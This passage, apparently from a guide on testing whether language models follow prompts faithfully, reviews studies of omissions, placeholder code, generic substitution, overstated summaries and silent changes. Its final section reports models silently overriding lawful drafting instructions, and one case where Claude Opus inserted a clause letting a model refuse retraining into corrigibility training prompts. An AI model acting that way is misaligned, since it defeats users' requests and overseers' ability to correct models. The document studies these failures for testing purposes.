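
Models sometimes fail openly. In one experiment, Eliav gave models documents of facts about a fictional universe and asked questions that contained a mistake, such as the wrong width for a star. Claude Haiku never refused to answer when the document was about 2,000 tokens long, but it refused 89.6% of the time at about 128,000 tokens. These refusals were failures that a user could see, since the correct width was in the document.

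### Many requirements at once

If a model meets each requirement in 95% of answers and its failures are independent, it will meet all ten of ten requirements in 60% of answers and all twenty of twenty in 36%, by the multiplication from the first chapter. To meet all twenty in 95% of answers, it would need to meet each one about 99.7% of the time.

Real failures aren't independent, partly because they cluster. A model that stops after outage 12 misses eight parts at once. In the extreme case where 5% of answers are empty and the rest are complete, each part is present 95% of the time, and so is the full set, however many parts there are.

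Adding requirements can also make each one harder to meet, which lowers the joint rate. Harada and colleagues measured this by varying the number of requirements from one to ten on the same 216 writing tasks. The table shows how often four of the models met an average requirement and how often they met all ten. The two predictions are the average rate raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Each requirement, alone | Each requirement, among ten | All ten, predicted from the rate alone | All ten, predicted from the rate among ten | All ten, observed |
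|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Harada and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using a separate success rate for each type of requirement. Across six models, predictions for prompts with ten requirements were off by an average of 34 percentage points when the rates came from testing each requirement alone, but by only 2 points when the rates came from prompts with ten requirements. Multiplying the rates therefore worked well in this test when they came from prompts with the same number of requirements. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

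An average rate can also hide one requirement that nearly always fails. In a coding test from the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of requirements when it had six style rules, but it met all six only 1% of the time. It kept every line within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when there were five others, so it could not have met all six in more than 2%.

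### From 10 rules to 500

IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), used many more instructions, all of a single kind. The model had to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. A program can easily find a missing word, so this is a fairly direct test of omission.

In a review of earlier work, Kutomanov reports that the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when asked to include 500. The other 160 were missing or wrong, and most errors at high counts were omissions. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4o declined from the start. With 150 to 200 words, models failed noticeably more often on the last third of the list than on the first third. At the highest counts, the errors were spread evenly across the list.

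These results are for 2025 models, and they measure more than whether a model keeps track of its instructions. The report had to be coherent, so IFScale repeated the request if a model simply listed the words. A model might therefore leave out a word it has kept track of because the word doesn't fit the report.

The prompts in Eliav's 2026 experiment, which had 10 to 160 rules, are closer to ordinary ones. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often a short essay followed every rule, averaged over the formats and placements of the rules.

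| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

No model wrote a single perfect essay with 120 or 160 rules.

Claude Sonnet 5's score fell much faster than multiplication would predict. If each further set of ten rules had been as easy as the first and independent of the others, the model would have followed all 20 rules in 0.938² ≈ 88% of essays, all 40 in 77% and all 80 in 60%. These predictions should, if anything, have been too low, because the added rules were about single words and generally easier than the five fixed ones. The extra rules must have made one another, or the fixed rules, harder to follow.

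A model can score zero even if it followed most of its instructions. If it followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, it would write a perfect essay only 1.7% of the time. The scores also reflect more than omission, because Eliav doesn't separate missing words from banned words that the model used.

### Measuring instruction capacity

Rule counts are hard to compare between these tests because an exact word count is harder to meet than one required word, and all the rules constrain the same text. In October 2026, Kutomanov proposed measuring a model's "instruction capacity" with a task whose instructions are all of the same kind and don't interfere with one another.

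The model receives a list of rules such as "james -> hang" and "reign -> steal", followed by a meaningless text made of random nouns in lines of ten. It must copy the text, replacing every word that has a rule. For example, "reign cab reign luck" becomes "steal cab steal luck". The words come from a list of 2,220 one-syllable nouns, each a single token. No replacement word occurs in the original text or on the left-hand side of another rule, so applying one rule never changes what another requires.

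A program works out the correct output and compares it with the model's, line by line. Each required word replacement is one trial, scored 1 if the right word is there and 0 if it isn't. A wrong word, an unreplaced word and a missing line all score 0, so the task measures failures in general and not only omissions.

Kutomanov sent 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each request had 1 to 256 rules and a text of 20 to 10,240 words, and together the requests produced 642,430 trials.

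The next step is to estimate how much each kind of load reduces the chance of a correct replacement. Kutomanov does this in logits. If π is the probability of a correct replacement, its logit is

η = ln(π / (1 − π))

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and 95% has a logit of 2.94. Kutomanov starts from the logit under the lightest possible load, 18.81, and subtracts a cost for each kind of load:

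| Load | Cost in logits |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of rules | 0.43 |
| Applying a rule in place 65 to 128 on the list instead of the first | 1.05 |
| Replacing every word of the text instead of very few | 9.35 |
| Doubling the distance from the start of the output, once the output is fairly long | 2.67 |

The model was much less accurate when a larger share of the words needed replacing. With eight rules, it got about half of the replacements right when the text had only eight distinct words, all of which had to change, and practically all of them right when the text had 64 distinct words.

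Some requests were also harder than others under the same load, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 logits. If a typical request has a 95% success rate, one that is a standard deviation harder has a rate of about 63%. Failures therefore cluster in certain requests, even though the rules are independent.

### Working backwards to a capacity

These estimates give a probability for a given number of rules. Capacity is the inverse, the number of rules at which that probability falls to a target of 95%.

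Because requests differ in difficulty, a typical request needs a logit of 4.97, not 2.94, for the average over all requests to be 95%. This leaves 18.81 − 4.97 = 13.84 logits to spend on rules. Each added rule has two costs. It makes the list longer, and the model has to apply it at its own place in the list. If *m* is the number of rules and *R*(*r*) is the cost of applying the rule in place *r*, the total is

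C(*m*) = 0.43 · log₂ *m* + *R*(2) + *R*(3) + … + *R*(*m*)

The capacity is the value of *m* at which C(*m*) reaches 13.84. By the 37th rule, the length of the list accounts for about 2.2 logits and the rules' positions account for about 11.

Kutomanov calculated a capacity of 38.1 rules (95% confidence interval ±6.1) from smooth curves and 36.6 rules (±5.4) from the unsmoothed estimates behind them. When the model has to replace every word, that alone uses more than 9 logits of the allowance, leaving enough for 17.6 rules by the first method and 18.7 by the second.

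The calculation behind the first result adds up the place penalties of all the rules, whereas a single replacement incurs only its own rule's penalty. Kutomanov points out that the result therefore doesn't mean GPT-4o mini gets 95% of replacements right with up to 37 rules. With 38 rules and everything else at its lightest, the fitted equation still gives a single replacement a success rate well above 99%.

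The lightest conditions, which combine a short text with very few replacements, are also impossible with that many rules. If one distinct word in 16 has a rule, 38 rules require a text of at least 608 words, and length begins to reduce accuracy at around 274 words. The capacity is therefore an index calculated from the estimates. It could be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't guarantee that a prompt with 37 instructions will work.

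Kutomanov has so far measured only one model, which is more than two years old, so there is nothing to compare the result with. The measurement cost about $6 at list prices. The same procedure could cost up to about $9,500 for GPT-6 Astra, which can write much longer outputs. Stronger models might have a larger capacity and also respond differently to each kind of load.

It is also unclear how many replacement rules an ordinary instruction is equivalent to. Unlike the replacement task, an instruction such as "List three actions with their owners" requires the model to understand the notes. Kutomanov suggests adding a real prompt to the replacement task and measuring how much accuracy falls, but hasn't yet tested this.

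The experiment gives more direct evidence about early stopping. In 995 of the 2,958 requests (33.6%), GPT-4o mini skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end of the text. Each doubling of the text's length multiplied the odds of such an error by about 11. For a given length and share of replaced words, the number of rules made no difference. A long output may therefore lose parts even when the instructions are few and simple.

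### Short answers and unfinished code

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions in more ordinary requests. They use "laziness" to mean that a model answers only some parts of a request or stops too soon. GPT-4o covered three of five required topics in an explanation of quantum mechanics, listed five of eight requested challenges in AI alignment, and wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. The list of challenges ended at the fifth, with no sign that any were missing.

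Ma and Liu report only five combinations of model and prompt, three for GPT-4o and two for a DeepSeek model. That is enough to show that such omissions happen, but not how often.

The list of challenges also shows how a coverage score can be too high. Ma and Liu calculated the score mainly by looking for expected keywords, and the answer scored 0.90 even though it left out three of the eight requested items. Counting the items gives 5/8, or 0.63. An answer can mention most of the expected concepts in fewer items than the user asked for, so a tester should count the requested parts where possible.

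When writing code, a model can appear to include a function it left unfinished by writing the function's name and then a placeholder such as "# Your code here". A tester who counts functions will count it as present. Anyone who reads the function will see the placeholder, so the omission isn't entirely silent, but someone who asked for a finished program may not read every function.

Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, studied this in 24 open models. They gave each model the opening of a Python function, with a description of what the function should do, and let the model continue the file. On 164 standard problems, 11 of 21 comparable models began at least 10% of the functions with a placeholder comment. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B began 34.8% of them this way.

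The surrounding file strongly affected how often models left functions unwritten. When the function above was finished, the median model left 3.0% of functions unwritten. When the function above contained only "# Your code here" and a command that does nothing, the median was 98.4%. The models nearly always copied the same kind of placeholder they had seen. The median also varied with the comment at the top of the file, from 61.8% when it suggested a programming exercise to 18.2% when it suggested a set of solutions.

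Models leave placeholders only partly because they can't write the code. When Zhang and colleagues prevented Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B from starting with a placeholder, the share of problems it solved rose by 7.3 percentage points. For most of the other models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Many of the placeholders may therefore have replaced code that would have been wrong anyway.

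This is weak evidence about direct instructions because the models were continuing a file, and exercise files often contain unfinished functions. When Zhang and colleagues presented the problems as a chat and let the models answer freely, the effect disappeared. A related problem could still affect coding tools that complete a file as the programmer types. In real files from GitHub, a typical model wrongly left 0.5% of functions unwritten, but 7.1% when a function earlier in the file was unfinished.

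### Why models leave things out

Ma and Liu suggest, but didn't test, that models learned to prefer short answers because human raters marked down long-winded ones during training. GPT-4o's essay grew from 326 words to 988 when they added an instruction to give as much detail as possible, which supports their explanation because it shows the model was able to write a longer essay. But they also increased the randomness of the output in that condition, and the same change made the list of alignment challenges slightly shorter.

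A preference for brevity can't easily explain the other results. Eliav's essays had a required length regardless of the number of rules, and the correct output in the replacement task is always as long as the input.

Another possible cause is a limit on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text as it writes. With more instructions, the relevant one may be harder to pick out. This would fit Kutomanov's finding that GPT-4o mini applied rules late in the list less reliably. In a 2026 study by Mittal that Kutomanov reviews, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% or more, which suggests that the models could follow the instruction but had stopped attending to it.

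Reasoning may help for the same reason. In Harada and colleagues' test, o3-mini met all ten requirements 53% of the time at low reasoning effort and 78% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1 went through the requirements one by one in its written reasoning. But none of these experiments measured attention inside the model, so they don't establish the cause.

Finally, the instructions may conflict. Harada and colleagues dropped 10 of IFEval's 25 types of requirement, mostly because they were hard to combine with others, and allowed only compatible combinations of the remaining 15. Even compatible requirements can make each other harder to meet. The 79-character limit may have become so difficult because another rule required a licence notice, which can have long lines. In Eliav's essays, every required word had to fit within the same word count.

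A tester can try to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the model gives all 20 outages when each needs one line but not when each needs a paragraph, the output's length is probably the problem. The model may favor short outputs, or it may lose its place in the list. Numbering the outages in the request should help only if it loses its place. If repeating the instructions at the end of the request restores the missing parts, the model had probably lost track of them.

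To check whether requirements conflict, the tester can try them in pairs, or try to write one answer by hand that meets them all. If no such answer is possible, the best a model can do is say what it left out and why.

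## Generic content and unneeded abstraction

Counting the parts of an incident report doesn't show whether its content was kept. The report can have all five sections, three actions and an owner for each, and still contain very little of what the engineer wrote.

Suppose the engineer also wants a summary for the warehouse staff, who need to know which orders were late, and a short script that switches off the retries. The table compares what the engineer wrote with what a model might return.

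| In the request or the notes | In the output |
|---|---|
| A summary for warehouse staff | A summary for "stakeholders" |
| Raise the connection limit to 120 | Follow best practice for connection limits |
| Retries probably made the outage worse | Retries made the outage worse |
| A script that switches off retries | A configurable framework for managing retry policies |

The standard audience and the principle are examples of generic substitution. The claim about retries has lost only one word, but without it a reader can't tell that the engineer was unsure. The framework may well be able to switch off retries, but it solves a wider problem than the engineer had, and somebody has to maintain it.

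### Eight parts of a request

Peng scored separately whether an output filled a slot and whether it filled it with the right content. An output can score well on the first and badly on the second, which Peng calls the "structural-fidelity split".

Each full prompt in the experiment had eight parts: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how the result should feel. For example, in a prompt for a five-day guide to New York, "who" included first-time and returning tourists, and "how much" included 15 to 20 major attractions and a length of 3,000 to 4,000 words.

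Peng wrote 30 tasks in travel, business analysis and technical documentation, then made seven more versions of each prompt by deleting one part at a time, a method called ablation. Every version kept the "What" part, which names the task. Six models generated outputs in Chinese, and three of them also did so in English and Japanese. These 12 model-language pairs gave 12 × 30 × 8 = 2,880 outputs.

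The judge model, DeepSeek-V3, first gave each output an overall mark from 1 to 5. It then scored each part 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the slot was filled, and again for whether the content matched the full prompt. The content score for the whole output is a weighted average:

content score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₈*f*₈

Here *f* is the score for a part and *w* is its weight, or how important it is for that kind of task. If all eight parts counted equally, an output with one part completely wrong would still score 0.875. An output would fall below 0.8 only if several parts were weak or one bad part had a large weight.

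As the first chapter mentioned, 25.7% of the Chinese outputs, and 58.6% of the 634 English outputs that had both scores, got the full overall mark of 5 despite a content score below 0.8. The overall mark could hardly have distinguished these outputs, because 84.7% of all the Chinese outputs got a 5. Peng (2026) had already found this ceiling effect in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, where the same judge gave three competing ways of structuring a prompt average marks of 4.93, 4.98 and 4.98.

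### What people thought of the same outputs

Two people rated 60 of the outputs without seeing the judge's scores.

| Outputs | Number | Overall mark, judge | Overall mark, people | Content score, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark, content score below 0.8 | 25 | 5.00 | 3.12 | 0.60 |
| Full mark, content score 0.9 or more | 15 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.76 |
| From full prompts | 10 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 0.72 |
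| Mark of 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.62 |

The judge gave 5 to the outputs with hidden deficits, while people gave them 3.12. People gave only 3.90 to outputs that the judge considered good in every respect, so more than half of the 1.88-point gap is general leniency by the judge. The deficits account for at most about 0.8 points.

Even that difference is uncertain, because the two raters hardly agreed on overall marks. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.006, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One rater gave the full-prompt outputs and the outputs with the judge's lowest marks the same average, 3.60. The raters agreed better on the content scores, which also matched the judge's scores more closely than the overall marks did. This supports scoring parts separately, though both raters were research collaborators and one already knew the eight-part scheme.

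Peng developed that scheme and co-founded a company that makes software for writing such prompts, which the paper discloses. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the six models tested, so it judged some of its own outputs.

Peng argues that models restore the outline of a deleted part but not its content. If so, deleting a part should lower the content score and leave the slot score almost unchanged. Taken at face value, one of the results contradicts this. The prediction that the slot score would fall held in 83% of the Chinese analyses and 89% of the English ones, while the prediction that the content score would fall held in only 17% and 0%.

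### Guessing an intention and following an instruction

Peng illustrates the split with three outputs from prompts that each had a part deleted. In one, the judge gave a business analysis full marks although it used neither SWOT nor Porter, two methods that the full prompt specified. That requirement was in the deleted part, so the model could only have met it by guessing.

Only the full prompt tests whether a model follows a direct instruction, because deleting part of the prompt makes the model guess an unstated intention. The 25.7% and 58.6% figures combine results from both kinds of prompt, so they don't measure how often models replace specific content that the user asked for.

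There is less evidence on full prompts. For the ten that people rated, people gave an average content score of 0.72 and the judge gave 0.85, so the models may have missed some of what the prompt stated. In a separate experiment, Peng varied how much emphasis the prompt put on each part. Three models had average content scores of 0.97 to 0.99 when the emphasis was sensible, equal or slightly distorted, and 0.75 when the most and least important parts swapped emphasis. The high scores suggest that models usually keep what a complete prompt specifies, but they come from judge models, and the judge in the main experiment gave higher scores than people did.

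Prompts with an instruction deleted are still useful as a baseline for measuring how much difference that instruction makes. An output for another audience is a failure of fidelity if the full prompt names warehouse staff, but not under the shorter prompt, which names no audience.

Comparing the full and shortened prompts works best for details that a model is unlikely to produce by default. The content score stayed at 0.7 or higher in 55.0% of cases after the method was deleted from the prompt, but in only 15.6% after the audience was deleted. A sensible list of steps is therefore weak evidence that the model used the steps in the prompt.

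Peng also asked two models which parts they could predict from a task's title and subject alone. They rated only 10% of the locations in travel tasks as predictable, but outputs produced without the location reached the 0.7 threshold 85% of the time. Peng attributes this to the partial credit that any plausible location earns. The models rated none of the audiences or quantities as predictable, so those are better parts to test.

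### When "many" becomes "no"

Generic content can also come from what a model learned about a topic in training. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models reference material that covered some or all of a three-part question. For example, a prospective student might ask about tuition, living costs and part-time work when the material covers only tuition.

Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to use only the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

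Most of the remaining answers overstated the source material. According to the source, many job sites prohibit bots, but the answer was just "No". In another answer, "Most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". An applicant who reads that might not look for a programme that accepts a lower score.

Under Mohammadi's rule for the judge, a paraphrase with the same meaning is fine, but dropping a qualifier or changing "may" to "will" counts as an added claim. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, flagged added claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same answers, flagged 17% of Haiku's and 19% of Llama's.

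It is hard to say which judge is more accurate. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with the first judge on 20 and the second on 22. Most of the disagreements were about added claims. In one case, involving a dropped "most", Mohammadi later decided the judge's reading was better. The study has only 30 cases, all written by one person, so it is better evidence of what the failure looks like than of how common it is.

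A model can make a similar error by giving a definite answer when evidence is lacking. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 was asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. It acknowledged that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

### Summaries that claim more than the study

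The largest of these experiments is Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three kinds of broad claim:

- a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the original might say what happened in one sample
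- a recommendation, where the original might only describe a result

One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this purpose, and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

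The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim when the original had none. The second prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made summaries worse for every model they tried it on except Claude. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, but they didn't test this. Overall, the three Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

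Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. But those experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might exaggerate more.

The measure counts a change from past to present tense as a broader claim. In one published example, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of cancer in the abstract but "is associated" with it in the summary. Many readers would consider that summary faithful. For the four older models, the number of summaries with a new broad claim always equals the number that moved from past to present tense, so tense may explain much of the result. Omitting a trial's dose and duration is a clearer failure.

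*Generics in science communication* offers a possible explanation for the broad claims. Language models rated unquantified scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or experts did. A model that overrates such claims might also overuse them, but the ratings don't prove that this is why models make broad claims.

### Newer tests of lost doubt

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models change how certain a claim sounds. It isn't a replication of the earlier study, which measured how widely a claim applies. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini compared each original with its rewrite and judged which sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

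Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, models changed its level of certainty in 37.5% to 64.0% of outputs, depending on the model. When asked to rewrite the finding as a *New York Times* report, they did so in 44.3% to 75.3% of outputs. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim more certain as to make it less certain. In one example, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease.

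The paraphrasing results are better evidence about fidelity, since a request for a news story arguably invites bolder wording. The human annotators agreed little about how certain a sentence sounded (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the judge matched their average view better than a typical annotator did. The percentages include slight changes that some readers wouldn't notice.

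*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested summaries and plain-language versions of clinical documents. Its benchmark has 1,200 documents with 9,184 pairs, each linking a cue such as "possible" to a target such as "pneumonia". Without an instruction to preserve uncertainty, three models often kept the original level of certainty in fewer than half of the pairs, and about two in five pairs came out as definite statements. A program extracted the pairs, and reviewers found 82% of a sample correct, so some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors.

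In both studies, prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Du and colleagues told the models to keep hedged statements hedged, which gives a model more guidance than a general request for accuracy.

Findings on randomness conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad claims when they set it to zero, and recommend doing so. Belem and colleagues found that always taking the most likely next token, which amounts to the same setting, increased the changes in certainty, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies used different models and measures, so a tester should try both zero and nonzero randomness.

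### Telling an agent to keep code simple

In code, an abstraction is a layer that hides details or covers several cases, such as a function that other parts of the program can share. It is useful when the program needs it, but a retry framework isn't useful to an engineer who will only ever switch retries off.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent had to add features to its existing code. One prompt just asked for a working program. Another told the agent to minimise, among other things, trivial wrappers (functions that do little more than call another function), helper methods, abnormal defensive checks and single-use variables.

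They measured the code's verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity in functions with many branches. The table shows the results under the plain prompt, then under the prompt for simpler code.

| Model | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
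| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The instructions clearly changed the code. GPT-5.5's verbosity came close to the average of 0.19 for 473 human-written projects. But the model passed about 18 stages instead of 29, where passing a stage requires every test to succeed, including those from earlier stages. GPT-5.4 passed three fewer stages, which could be chance. Only GPT-5.4's code improved as the models added features. Code from the other two continued to get worse, though from a better starting point.

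These results don't show whether the agents avoided unneeded abstraction, because neither measure counts abstractions. An agent can lower its erosion score by splitting a large function into many small ones, which may produce the helper methods that the prompt warned against. The same prompt banned "god functions" that do everything, so the agent had to balance the two instructions.

Too little abstraction can be just as bad as too much. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, and wrote out the same two branches for each of seven options. A shared helper function would have removed most of the repetition.

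To test a ban on trivial wrappers, a tester could use a program to list every function that only calls another function, then compare the counts with and without the ban. A programmer would then have to decide which of the remaining wrappers are useful.

### Checking for specific content

Four checks would catch most of the substitutions in the incident report. A program can do part of each check, but a person or a judge model has to do the rest.

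| Check | What a program can do | What requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Names kept | Search the right section for each person, product and place | Whether the text suits the named audience |
| Numbers kept | Compare the numbers and units with those in the notes | Whether each number still describes the same thing |
| Qualifiers kept | Find words such as "probably", "may" and "most" in the notes | Whether each claim is as certain and as broad as before |
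| Steps kept as steps | Count the items and compare their order | Whether each item is still something a person can do |

The tester should record each qualifier together with its claim, as Du and colleagues did, and compare the pairs in the source and the output, because a qualifier can move from one claim to another. Suppose the notes say that retries probably made the outage worse and that all the connections were in use. If the model writes that retries made the outage worse and that all the connections were probably in use, a search for "probably" will find it even though both claims have changed.

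The list of cues in *Possible or Definite?* is a good starting point for checking words about certainty. It doesn't cover other limits on a claim, such as "in most shops", "over 26 weeks" or "compared with a placebo", so the tester has to add those. The tester should check for added limits as well as lost ones, because a model can add doubt that wasn't in the notes.

A useful test of a step is whether two people would agree that it is finished. Nobody can say when Tomasz Zielinski has finished "following best practice", but anyone can check whether he has raised the limit to 120.

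The audience is the hardest of these to check, because a model can put "For warehouse staff" above the same summary it would write for anyone. The tester can request the summary for two audiences, such as warehouse staff and the finance team, remove any mention of the audience, and ask someone to match each text to its reader. If that person gets only about 10 of 20 pairs right, which is what guessing would give, naming the audience made little visible difference.

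## Silent changes to what was asked

Suppose the notes tell Dana Okafor to switch off automatic retries, and the model writes "Switch off automatic retries, except for payments". It copied the other two actions exactly, so it could have copied this one. It could also have put the exception in a separate note for the engineer to accept or reject. Instead, payment retries will stay on, although nobody at the shop decided they should.

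The model may have silently overridden the engineer's instruction with its own judgement. The output alone rarely shows whether it did, because the exception could also come from habit, such as a phrase common in similar documents.

### Overrides in business drafts

AlShikh tested 15 models on 145 lawful, clear work orders from 12 business areas. The tasks included drafting negotiated payment terms and writing an HR policy. If a model weakened or altered what was asked without saying so, AlShikh counted it as a silent override.

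| Model | Silent overrides | Share of 145 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4% |
| Average of the other 11 | 6.5 | 4.5% |

The 13 models other than Anthropic's two had a combined rate of 5.8%. Every model received the same prompts, so AlShikh could also compare models prompt by prompt, and the gap between Claude and Gemini 4 Neon is very unlikely to be due to chance.

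These percentages count missing responses as containing no override. Among completed responses, AlShikh reports rates of 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable, which imply that about 11 of Opus's responses and 25 of Fable's were missing. If all of those had been overrides, the rates would have been 50.3% and 46.9%, so the true difference between the two models could be small.

The gap between Claude and the other models was widest in four fields:

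| Field | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| HR | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 or 13 prompts per field, so one prompt overridden by both Claude models would raise their rate in that field by about eight points. If those field sizes are right, the four fields account for 67 of the 105 Claude overrides. In the other eight fields, the Claude rate would be about 20%, compared with 4% for the other models. The gap therefore extends beyond sensitive subjects, though it is much larger there.

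All these figures come from the study's abstract, which doesn't state whether people or a judge model scored the drafts, or how often two scorers agreed. This matters because routine drafting can be hard to distinguish from overriding the request. For example, a lawyer might add "subject to applicable law" to a payment clause out of habit, and a strict scorer might count this as weakening the clause.

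Scoring errors that affect every model equally would make the measured gap smaller than the true one, by the formula in the chapter on judge models. But if Claude's drafts tend to have more extra clauses than other models' drafts, a scorer that treats those clauses as overrides could exaggerate the gap.

AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the result. Writer lists AlShikh as its co-founder and chief technology officer. It sells businesses AI agents that run on its own language models, so it competes with Anthropic for the kind of work in the test. Its platform also supports other developers' models, according to AI Engineer's conference listing for *When Vectors Break Down* (2025), so its interest isn't entirely one-sided. AlShikh posted the study on 2 December 2026, and other researchers have had only days to check it.

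### Asking the model why

AlShikh pushed back on 65 of the Claude overrides, each over four turns. In 75.4% of these conversations, the model explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In another 20.0%, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

These admissions are weak evidence about the cause. After a user has objected four times, agreeing is the easiest reply, so a model that added a clause out of habit might still agree that it had used its own judgement.

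In a case from the same week, Lundqvist (2026, *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*) used Claude Opus 5.5 to write prompts for generating training documents. The documents were meant to make a model more willing to accept correction and retraining, "even in extreme cases". Opus added a clause that let a model decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent.

The experiment then failed: the model never consented to retraining, however much of the material it had trained on. When Lundqvist pressed for an explanation, Opus admitted adding the clause but said its notes and the transcript contained no reason, so it could offer only a likely one. Lundqvist calls the case "highly anecdotal", but it illustrates the harm silent changes can do, since a user who hadn't found the clause might have concluded that the training method didn't work.

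A tester can look for the cause of a silent change by varying the instruction. For example, the tester could ask for the same contract twice, once with ordinary payment terms and once with harsh ones. If the model keeps the ordinary terms but softens the harsh ones, the difficulty of drafting a contract doesn't explain the change.

### One document with two claims

Zahraei and colleagues used this kind of pair to study summaries. Their dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs of documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, and the average length is 264 words. The documents in a pair share a template and differ only in the claim, which fits what the model has learned in the confirming version and conflicts with it in the opposing version. The basic prompt asks only for a one-sentence summary.

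A judge model gave each output one of eight labels. The table illustrates them with a made-up document in which a study confirmed that daily walking weakens the bones.

| Behaviour | Possible output | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A study confirmed that daily walking weakens the bones. | yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then a separate note that this contradicts medical evidence. | yes |
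| Hedging | A study claims that daily walking weakens the bones. | no |
| Editorial labelling | A study falsely concluded that daily walking weakens the bones. | no |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that daily walking weakens the bones. However, it strengthens them. | no |
| Interpretive reframing | This satirical text describes a study about walking. | no |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | no |
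| Silent inversion | A study confirmed that daily walking strengthens the bones. | no |

The faithfulness rate is the share of outputs with either of the first two labels. The main measure is the difference between the two versions:

FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the confirming documents faithfully and 66.7% of the opposing ones, a FaithGap of 32.3 percentage points. That was the largest gap with the basic prompt. The smallest was 3.8 points, for an early version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.

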